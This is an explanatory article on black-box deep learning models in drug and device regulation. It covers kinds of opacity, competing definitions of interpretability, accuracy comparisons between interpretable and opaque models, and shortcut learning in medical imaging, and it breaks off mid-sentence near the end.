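# Black-box deep learning models in regulatory decisions: interpretability, scientific understanding and approval

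## What is a black-box model, and where do regulators meet one?

A black-box model is a computer model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow, even with full access to its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The term applies mostly to deep learning, the methods behind current systems for reading medical images, predicting the properties of molecules and generating text. Agencies that decide whether medicines, chemicals and medical devices can be sold now receive evidence from such models. These agencies developed their review methods for experiments and statistical analyses whose steps an expert can check one at a time. With a deep learning model, the expert can check how the developer built it and how often it is right, but usually not why it gave a particular answer.

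This kind of opacity is older than deep learning. In 2004, the philosopher Paul Humphreys described computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to inspect, according to Doboszewski and Elder's study of opaque methods in astronomy, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026). Neural networks, the models that deep learning produces, add another difficulty that comes from how they work.

### From input to output

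A neural network is a long mathematical function made up of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, the activation function:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the bias and σ is the activation function. One common σ leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. For example, a neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1.5, and a bias of 1 computes 0.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 1 + 1 = 0.5 and outputs 0.5. If the first input falls from 2 to 0.5, the sum becomes −0.25 and the neuron outputs 0.

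The neurons are arranged in layers. An input layer receives the data, such as the brightness of every pixel in a scan or a coded description of a molecule. Hidden layers process these numbers in turn, and an output layer gives the result, such as the probability that the tissue is cancerous. A "deep" network has many hidden layers. The *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes each layer as learning to turn its input into a slightly more abstract representation. Networks for images, for instance, slide small filters across the picture to detect edges and textures, and later layers combine these into larger patterns.

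Developers find the weights by training the network rather than choosing them by hand. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the usual procedure in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Developers choose the architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of the neurons, and give the weights starting values. They then feed in examples with known answers and measure the network's errors with a loss function, such as the squared difference between prediction and answer. A learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Finally, the developers test the network on examples that were not used in training. If it does badly, they change the settings and start over.

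All of this arithmetic can be inspected, but it can be hard to interpret. A simple formula might predict liver injury from dose, age and one blood test. Each of its three weights applies to a named quantity, so a reader can see which of them raised a patient's score. In a deep network, only the first layer's weights apply directly to the original inputs. A weight in the tenth layer multiplies a number that already combines thousands of inputs and usually has no name in chemistry or medicine. Its effect on the result also depends on which other neurons the same input has switched on. The number of weights adds to the difficulty. If every neuron in a layer of 1,000 connects to every neuron in the next layer of 1,000, there are a million weights between those two layers.

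*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* includes a remark by the philosophers Beisbart and Räz that humans cannot follow these computations within a reasonable time. They are right, but even someone who carried out every multiplication would get the correct output without knowing which property of the molecule had made the difference. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) attributes the difficulty to meaning, since a network's logic is formally precise but "largely semantically unintelligible". Because the network develops its own procedure during training, nobody can say which algorithm its weights carry out.

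### Kinds of opacity

A model can be opaque for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Burrell named three in a 2016 paper that Doboszewski and Elder summarise. A company or a state may keep the model secret, people may lack the technical training to understand it, or the model may be so large and complex that even an expert with every file cannot follow it.

Secrecy is less of a problem for a regulator than for the public, because an agency can ask for the files. The European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) says that the agency may request the full architecture, training data and development logs of a high-impact model in a clinical trial, unless it has already qualified the method for that use. Secrecy can still be a problem when the applicant has bought the model from a supplier and does not hold these details.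 Hiring and training can remedy a lack of expertise, but they cannot remove a model's complexity. Complexity makes a model a black box in the strict sense, although many authors also use the term for secret models.

Complexity hides both how a network learns, meaning how it changes its own function in response to data, and what it has learned, a distinction drawn by the philosopher Florian Boge. The second matters more in a review. A network that grades prostate tissue may respond to the shape of the glands or to the stain that one laboratory happens to use, and either way it could score the same on that laboratory's slides. A reviewer would also want to know whether the feature the network responds to has any real connection with the disease. The philosopher Emily Sullivan calls a lack of evidence on this point "link uncertainty".

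Sources differ on whether the learning itself is opaque. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), a paper on AI in mathematics, treats the training procedure as transparent because the update rule is known, public repositories hold working code for it, and students in a first course often write their own version. On that account, the opacity begins with the finished network. Stein and Raidl argue that even a network's designers do not fully understand the path its weights take during training. They point to effects that researchers are still working to explain, such as "grokking", in which a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. The two positions are compatible, because someone can know the rule behind every update and still be unable to say why training settled on these particular weights.

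Stein and Raidl trace this learning opacity to three properties that neural networks share with complex systems in nature. The first is sensitivity to the starting weights. Small differences between two sets of starting weights can grow during training, just as a tiny difference in the position of a ball on the peak of a gable roof can decide which side it rolls down. The second is feedback, since each update changes the network that the algorithm uses to compute the next one. The third is sensitivity to the training data. Removing these properties would change how such systems learn, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. Their argument is conceptual and relies on an analogy with the natural sciences.

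If small differences at the start of training can lead to a different network, a regulator cannot tell from a description of the training how the finished network will behave, and has to examine that particular network. Developers can lock a model so that use does not change it and the same input always gives the same output, but this does not make its behaviour easier to understand.

### Interpretability, explainability and transparency

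The terms interpretability, explainability and transparency recur in regulatory writing about these models. The European Medicines Agency defines them in its glossary. A system is interpretable if a human user can trace its exact behaviour and output in an understandable way. It is explainable if it provides explanations, often indirect, for its actions. It is transparent if the flow of information within the model can be fully traced.

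The three-variable formula for liver injury is interpretable. A deep network with a heat map, which marks the regions of a scan that most influenced the result, is partly explainable but still hard to interpret. The heat map is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate procedure produces it after training. SHAP and LIME, the best-known methods for dividing a prediction among its input features, also produce post-hoc explanations.

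Authors do not consistently use the terms with these meanings, and neither does the agency. It defines transparency and interpretability separately in its glossary but writes of "transparent (i.e., interpretable) models" in the main text. Taken literally, its definition of transparency would fit any network with open weights, since anyone can follow the numbers from layer to layer. But the agency calls these architectures non-transparent, so by transparency it must mean that people can understand how a model works.

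In the United States, the FDA glossary nearly reverses the two terms, using "explainability" for a system's mechanisms and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output. A third usage comes from medicine. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) defines terms for software that analyses tissue slides, and it defines transparency by what developers disclose.

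| Term | European Medicines Agency | FDA glossary | Innani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A human user can trace the system's exact behaviour and output | The meaning of the output, given the purpose of the system | A pathologist can understand the reasoning from the model's structure or direct outputs, with no added explanation |
| Explainability | The system provides explanations for its actions, often indirect ones | A representation of the mechanisms by which the system operates | Faithful and suitable evidence accompanies the output |
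| Transparency | One can fully trace the flow of information within the model | No entry | Developers disclose enough for others to examine, reproduce, monitor and govern the system |

The FDA's glossary is educational and has no legal force, so the mismatch is not a conflict between rules, but it still does harm. A company that promises an "explainable" model could mean a heat map or an account of the mechanism. Innani and colleagues argue that this ambiguity makes it harder to decide how much explainability evidence is enough for approval.

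The European definitions of interpretability and explainability are more useful because they distinguish between understanding the model itself and receiving reasons for its output from another source. Disclosure of how developers built, trained and tested a model differs from both, and "methodological transparency" is a clearer name for it. A company can fully disclose these methods even for a network that nobody can interpret.

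"Validation" is similarly ambiguous. Machine-learning developers often use the word for the stage at which they compare candidate models and tune their settings, before the final test. In medicine and its regulation, it means showing that something is fit for its purpose. To avoid confusion, the FDA calls the data used in the developers' stage "tuning data". In discussions of approval, validation normally means evidence about the finished model.

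### Three regulatory settings

In an application for approval, a model's output serves as evidence about another product, such as a drug. A company might predict from a molecule's structure that it will not damage the liver, and use the prediction to support the first dose in humans or to omit an animal study. Or a network might measure tumours on scans from a clinical trial, and those measurements might form the primary endpoint, the main outcome by which the trial is judged. The European Medicines Agency expects both kinds of use, and classes a model that affects the primary endpoint of a late-stage trial as having high regulatory impact. An error there could bias the estimate of a drug's benefit even if no doctor or patient ever saw the model's output. *DIA*, a report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) from an industry meeting in Philadelphia, describes FDA officials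 as seeing a growing number of submissions that combine AI with real-world evidence, meaning evidence from sources such as health records.

In other cases, the model is the product under review. Paige Prostate and Ibex Galen, which look for cancer in images of tissue, both have regulatory approval. Such software may assist a specialist, for example by showing a radiologist where an abnormality might be, or it may work alone, for example by identifying normal X-rays and writing the reports. Its errors affect individual patients and can continue to do so for as long as the product is in use. Innani and colleagues caution that most AI models in pathology lack the years of validation behind older medical devices, and that researchers have studied their failure modes too little. The same software can also be both a product under review and a source of trial data. When a trial relies on a diagnostic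 device to produce its data, the European Medicines Agency assesses whether the device is adequate for this purpose, although classifying software as a device is outside the agency's remit.

Agency staff use opaque models too. In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an employee tool built on a large language model, a network that generates text. At the launch the FDA said staff were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical protocols and to identify high-priority targets for inspection. It can also summarise reports of adverse events and compare product labels. According to RAPS, FDA sources told STAT News that the launch was "rushed" and that the agency was overstating what the tool could do, but one reviewer who had tried it found that its answers seemed accurate.

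Eglovitch reports in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (2026) that the FDA announced Elsa 4.0 and HALO in May 2026. Elsa 4.0 can analyse quantitative data and run custom agents. HALO is a platform that merges some 40 sources of application data, which staff will be able to query through Elsa. The FDA states that human experts verify the inputs, the analysis and the use of the outputs, but neither of its two announcements gives an error rate. The programme's direction is now less certain. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) cites a Bipartisan Policy Center count in which the agency's reported uses of AI rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, then describes the departure of the commissioner and the chief AI officer who had promoted Elsa. The acting commissioner still calls AI a top priority. Under Executive Order 14434, federal agencies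 now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026), so recent announcements may use that term.

Elsa supplies no evidence about a product, and no applicant has to defend it. The risk is that its summaries may omit something a reviewer would have noticed in the original. Disputes about approval concern the models that companies submit, either as evidence or as products. For these models, the agency has to decide whether the model is reliable enough for its stated role, called its context of use, and whether the benefits of the drug, chemical or device outweigh its risks, given the model's likely errors. It can draw on records of how the developers built the model, tests on data not used to develop it, explanations of individual outputs, and scientific knowledge of the underlying mechanism. How much of this it needs depends on the harm a wrong output could do and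 on what other evidence is available. For example, a toxicity prediction needs far stronger support when it replaces an animal study than when it only agrees with one.

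## Does high accuracy require an opaque model?

There is little reason to accept an opaque model where an interpretable one performs just as well. But many developers assume that a model has to be opaque to be highly accurate, because simple models miss patterns in complicated data and the models that find those patterns are too complex for people to follow. If they are right, a regulator who insisted on interpretable models would have to accept more wrong predictions about toxicity or disease.

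The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start, instead of black boxes explained afterwards. Her claim is strongest for structured data, such as tables with columns for age or blood pressure, where each column has a natural meaning. She writes that deep networks often do no better than much simpler models when such data is carefully prepared. She allows that some applications might need a complete black box, but had not yet met one in her own work.

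Rudin offers a technical reason why accurate interpretable models might be common. Because a dataset is finite, many different models can fit it almost equally well, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes at least one interpretable model. A larger dataset tends to rule out more of the candidates, so the argument should work best for small datasets.

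She also points out that benchmarks compare algorithms on fixed data, whereas analysts can correct the data once they see what a model has learned. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger gains, and the most accurate models were simple. This was one project, not a controlled experiment, but it is an example of a benefit that benchmarks cannot measure.

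### How interpretable models work

The simplest interpretable models are rule lists and scoring systems. A rule list is a short series of if-then statements. One for liver injury might begin: if the daily dose is high and the compound dissolves readily in fat, predict injury. A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points, as doctors do with many existing risk scores. Algorithms can find such models by minimising

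(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

where λ sets the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Older methods add rules one at a time and can end up with 200 conditions where five would do, according to Rudin. Newer ones search for the best list as a whole, which is a hard computation but often feasible. A reviewer can read the entire model, work out any prediction by hand and see which facts have no effect on it. The rules can still be wrong about the world. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a rule-based method, warns that learned rules may reflect bias or measurement artefacts, and that nobody should treat them as diagnostic thresholds without checking them against expert knowledge.

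Generalised additive models (GAMs) are more flexible. They give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability of liver injury, β₀ is a constant, and fⱼ is the curve for feature xⱼ. The link function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the features' contributions can be added. For a probability p, g is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose β₀ is −2 and a patient's dose, age and blood test contribute 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. The total is −0.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 45%. If every curve is a straight line, the GAM is an ordinary linear or logistic regression. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used modern version, builds its curves from many small decision trees.

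A reviewer can plot each curve and check whether the risk rises with dose and where it jumps. Curves of this kind can expose errors, as when a pneumonia model scored patients with asthma as being at lower risk. But a sum of separate curves cannot represent a drug that is harmful only in patients with weak kidneys. For that, the model needs terms for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

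Each pair term is a surface that a reviewer can view as a contour map. Adding pair terms can greatly reduce error. When Koike (2026), in *BAM*, used EBMs to predict bicycle hire, adding them cut the typical error from 99.8 to 49.4. Pair terms cannot capture interactions among three or more features, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy where these interactions dominate.

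None of these models works directly on images, because a pixel has no fixed meaning. The same pixel may show a gland in one slide and empty glass in the next. Interpretable image models therefore keep a deep network for the early stages and restrict the last ones. A concept bottleneck network first estimates features that people can name, such as gland shape or the size of cell nuclei, and then predicts the diagnosis from those estimates alone. A reviewer can read the estimates and compare them with a pathologist's.

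A prototype network compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images. It computes a similarity score for each match and bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the scores. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) suggests using real patients as prototypes, so that a doctor could look up the record behind a match. In both designs, only the later steps of the reasoning are visible. A reviewer can see that the network matched two patches of tissue, but not why it computed a high similarity between them.

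### Comparisons on tables of data

Most comparisons of classifiers use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a model that separates toxic from harmless compounds, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic compound gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

On tabular clinical data, interpretable models can be about as accurate as opaque ones. Koike compared several models on 70,692 records of diabetes health indicators, each with 21 features. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.825, an explainable boosting machine (EBM) 0.829, and an EBM with pairwise terms 0.831. A neural network and XGBoost, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, both scored about 0.82, though Koike did not tune them. Other comparisons find that interpretable models are modestly less accurate.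 In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box scored 0.917 and a generalized additive model (GAM) 0.900. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which opaque combinations of models beat decision trees and rule lists by a limited margin.

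Broader surveys point the same way. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven kinds of GAM against seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned all of them extensively, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on a total of 430 datasets. The papers' authors preferred the neural network on 27% of the datasets and the GAM on 19%, and gave no clear verdict on almost half. Doohan and colleagues also compared the reported errors directly, using for the AUC the ratio

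log[(1 − AUC of the GAM) / (1 − AUC of the network)]

which is positive when the network does better. The values scattered around zero. Networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more predictors, which fits the Rashomon argument.

However, the review is a weak test of deep learning. Among the datasets for which papers reported the network's depth, 70% were modeled using a single hidden layer. The median dataset had 1,400 observations and seven predictors, and only 12 of the papers came from health and biomedicine.

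Much stronger opaque models for tables, called tabular foundation models, now exist. Developers train them in advance, typically on huge numbers of artificial tables. Given a new table, the model uses the rows with known answers as context and predicts the rest without further training. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on one such model, includes the October 2026 results of TabArena, a public benchmark with 38 classification and 13 regression datasets. TabArena gives methods Elo ratings, as in chess, where the difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. It also reports how far each method's error is, on average, from that of the best method on each dataset.

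| Model | Elo, all datasets | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 | 17.8% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |

On the usual Elo scale, XGBoost's lead over the EBM means that it should win on about 65% of datasets, while Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98%. A 20% gap in error also matters, since it could mean an AUC of 0.88 instead of 0.85. Rudin was comparing simple models with boosted trees and the neural networks of the time, and the EBM still performs fairly well against those, at least in classification. Her claim about tabular data is much weaker against the best current models than it was in 2019.

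It may still hold for many clinical questions. TabArena's datasets come from many fields, and a medical outcome can depend so heavily on unrecorded factors that every model reaches the same limit on accuracy, as may have happened with the diabetes data. Researchers are also trying to make foundation models readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of a GAM.

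### Molecules and images

The most relevant comparison for chemical safety uses data from Tox21, a US programme that has tested thousands of compounds in automated laboratory assays. In *Trade off predictivity and explainability for ML-powered predictive toxicology*, Wu, Huang and colleagues built models for 65 of these assays. They trained the models on 7,000 compounds and held back 660 for testing. For each assay, they combined 12 algorithms with seven ways of describing a molecule as a list of numbers, which gave 84 models. Several of the researchers work at the FDA's toxicology research centre, but the paper does not represent the agency's views. The table shows some of the test results, averaged over the assays.

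| Algorithm | Mean AUC, all seven descriptions | With ToxPrint | With MordRed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Support vector machine | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Deep network | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Deep network trained on many assays at once | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The choice of assay affected the results more than the choice of algorithm. Some assays were easy to predict with any method, and others were hard with all of them. Deep networks did slightly worse on average than linear regression, but the best methods were other kinds of opaque model.

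A model's readability also depends on its inputs. ToxPrint describes a molecule by 729 defined structural features, which a chemist can look up. With these inputs, linear regression tied for first among the 12 algorithms. With MordRed, which supplies 1,825 calculated properties, the opaque methods led by 0.03 AUC. A developer who wanted both a simple algorithm and inputs that a chemist can recognise would get an AUC about 0.05 lower than that of the best combination.

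These figures probably understate what deep learning can do with molecules. Wu and colleagues left most settings at their defaults and gave all the networks ready-made descriptions of the molecules. Newer networks can learn their own features from a molecule's structure, represented as a string of symbols or a graph of atoms and bonds. Wu and colleagues did not test these networks but thought they might be a "game changer". They noted that most published deep-learning models for predicting a chemical's effects from its structure were reported to be more accurate than earlier methods.

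Deep networks have a well-established advantage on images. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a deep network's top five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains here, but replies that prototype networks are "approximately as accurate" as the networks they came from, though she gives no figures in the essay. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later paper by Rudin and colleagues, extends the claim to several other designs. Even if they are right, the interpretable alternative is still a deep network with a readable final stage, so hardly anyone proposes classifying scans with a rule list. Sequences such as DNA pose a similar problem, because one letter means little without its neighbours.

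Prior knowledge can narrow the accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models when data have many features. Bektaş and Gönen describe a model that predicts tumour volume from the activity of genes. It groups the genes into known biological pathways and learns a weight for each group. It was at least as accurate as a random forest while using far fewer features, and a biologist can see how much weight each pathway received.

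### When a gap matters

A difference in AUC does not show how many decisions would change. The AUC summarises performance over every possible threshold, but a laboratory or clinic uses only one or a few, and a higher AUC does not guarantee fewer errors there. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 people have a disease, and that two models both detect 90% of them. If one correctly clears 80% of the healthy people and the other 82%, the first raises 1,900 false alarms and the second 1,710. The 190 extra false alarms may be unimportant if each leads to a repeat blood test, but they matter if each leads to a biopsy. Wu and colleagues report only the AUC, and according to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), TabArena also uses it for yes-or-no tasks, so neither comparison shows what would happen at the threshold a clinic or laboratory uses.

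Putting more effort into one model than the other can bias a comparison in either direction. Rudin objects to comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. By the same standard, the shallow networks in many of the papers that Doohan and colleagues reviewed were too weak a comparison for a GAM. In the Tox21 study, poorly chosen settings reduced the support vector machine's average AUC from above 0.8 to below 0.5. Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, reports that 76–97% of the variation in the review's results was between papers, and attributes this to differences in how research teams ran their tests. That is plausible, but datasets in the same paper also tend to come from the same field, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

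A fair test also needs more than one interpretable method, because a poor result from one decision tree does not show that interpretable models in general fail. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a compact formula, performed best at predicting quantities. For classification, the ranking of methods was not stable, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which method would do best.

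Calling a model "interpretable" can also overstate how easy it is to understand. With the software's default setting, an EBM for the 21-feature diabetes data can have up to 105 pair terms, which makes 126 plots. Koike argues that the curves and contours are often so irregular that an expert cannot check them against existing knowledge. His alternative allows only smooth hills and valleys, and with 15 of them it reached an AUC of 0.824 on the same data. A linear model with MordRed's 1,825 inputs is no easier to review as a whole. Unlike a deep network, though, such models give each term's exact contribution to a particular prediction, so a reviewer can list the largest contributions for one patient or compound and know that the list is correct. The meaning of the terms is less certain, because when two features overlap, as weight and body mass index do, the model can divide their joint effect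 between them in many ways without changing its accuracy.

Rudin proposes two policies. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require an organisation introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The European Medicines Agency already expects developers to show that transparent models perform inadequately before they use an opaque one. But the company that prefers the black box usually runs the comparison, and it has little incentive to tune the alternative well. To judge whether the comparison was fair, a reviewer would need to know which interpretable methods the company tried, how much it tuned each model, and how many errors each made at the intended threshold.

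## What can good test results hide?

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on held-out data, which are examples they set aside before training. They normally pick these at random from the same collection as the training examples, so both sets share the same hospitals, scanners and record-keeping habits. If one of these habits happens to coincide with a disease, a model can use it to predict the disease and will do just as well on the held-out examples. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it predicts the disease in the available data without any real connection to it.

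Doctors insert chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a network trained to find collapsed lungs on X-rays can learn to detect the drain instead. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two public collections of chest X-rays when the researchers left out the images with drains. Such a network would do worst in an emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung have not yet had a drain. The test score alone would not reveal this problem, which is the strongest practical reason for wanting to know how a model reaches its outputs.

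### Confounding by treatment

The best-known case comes from a large research project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But the project also tested a method that produced readable rules, and one of these rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

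The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. This is confounding by treatment: the outcome depends on both the illness and the care, so in a model with no data on the care, its effect appears to come from the patient's condition. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept them alive. Testing the model on held-out records could not expose the error, because doctors had treated those patients the same way.

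The team rejected the neural networks and chose logistic regression. Nobody had found the asthma rule inside the networks, but the team inferred that the networks must have learned it from the same data. The team could have corrected for that rule, but worried more that the networks might contain other, similar errors. For example, pregnant women might also receive aggressive care, and a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

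Caruana and colleagues later fitted a GAM with pair terms to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than that of logistic regression (0.843) or a random forest (0.846). The model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It also did so for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. An expert can delete or redraw the model's terms for these conditions.

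In both studies, people found the fault by reading an interpretable model. Testing at another hospital would probably not have revealed it, because other hospitals probably also give asthma patients extra care. Researchers could avoid the bias by changing or randomising the care, but Caruana and colleagues note that this is usually unethical. Whether the pattern is an error also depends on the model's purpose. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, who wants to predict outcomes under the usual care.

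### Recognising the source of an image

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. The model reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

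Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), so ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The images contained enough clues for a separate network to identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each institution. These clues don't help when all the X-rays come from one hospital, and the pneumonia model's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH.

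To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. In every group 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the institutions varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the two institutions | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
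| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Models that did better on held-out data from the two training institutions did worse on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the experiment is good evidence that the networks were using the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

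Testing at a new site exposed this fault, and inspection helped to explain it. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Hiding the token would not have solved the problem, because most other parts of the image also revealed which hospital it came from. Restricting the model to one hospital might not have solved it either, because another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error. The researchers had to look through the images themselves to find out why. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted.

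Models for detecting COVID-19 had a more extreme version of this problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced a design that several research groups had published. All the positive X-rays came from a collection gathered from publications and websites, and all the negative ones came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

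Saliency maps, a type of heat map, highlighted the markers that show the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. The swap cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280 in the positive image and raised them about a million-fold in the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. The external test had shown that something was wrong, and the saliency maps and the swapping experiment identified one of the causes.

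The fault extended beyond these reconstructions. According to *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* (2023), a systematic review by Roberts and colleagues found that methodological flaws and biases made the COVID-19 imaging models it examined unsuitable for clinical use.

### Current pathology models

The chest X-ray networks are several years old, but the problem persists in newer models. In pathology, many developers have moved to foundation models, which learn from large collections of unlabelled tissue images. A foundation model converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a smaller model uses to make a diagnosis. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) found that every model examined strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. When classifiers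 built on these models mistook one type of cancer for another, it was often because the image resembled images of the other type from the same centre.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined 20 models. On their main dataset, a simple classifier using the models' embeddings could distinguish tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.93 to 0.99. It could also identify the medical centre, with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. Tissue preparation, staining and scanning all leave traces. Even a network trained on ordinary photographs reached 0.91 for the centre.

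An embedding can contain this information without a diagnosis depending on it. Grisi and colleagues therefore measured whether biology or the medical centre has more influence on which images a model treats as similar. For each image they calculated

margin = (d_centre − d_biology) / (d_centre + d_biology)

Here d_centre is an image's average distance to the five nearest images from the same centre with different biology, and d_biology is its average distance to the five nearest images from other centres with the same biology. If these distances are 0.3 and 0.2, the margin is 0.2, and biology has the greater influence. If the margin is negative, the centre has the greater influence.

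The median margin was positive for 13 models and negative for seven, and the highest median was 0.20. The share of images with a margin of zero or less ranged from 9% to 99% across models. Grisi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on data in which they had deliberately linked the centre to the diagnosis. As they strengthened the link, classifiers built on models with low margins lost the most performance.

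The study shows that current models can easily learn this shortcut if, for example, one hospital supplies most of the cancers and another most of the healthy tissue. The links in the study were artificial, so it does not show that any approved product fails in this way. The researchers found the weakness by examining the models' embeddings, but they needed to know which centre each image came from, so their method cannot find a confounder that nobody has labelled. Correcting for known differences only partly helps. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a study by Kömen and colleagues in which performance still dropped between centres after they standardised the stains and statistically adjusted the embeddings.

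Pen marks can cause similar errors. Innani and colleagues list pen marks, tissue folds and scanner signatures among the artefacts that a pathology model should ignore. In the documented case, from dermatology, a network relied heavily on the ink that surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Testing the network on lesions without ink would expose the fault, but someone would first have to suspect that the ink mattered.

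### Equal scores, different behaviour

Whether a model uses a shortcut can also depend on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. Rudin calls such a group of models the Rashomon set. The danger is that these models may behave very differently in use, and their scores are no basis for choosing among them.

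A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model computes

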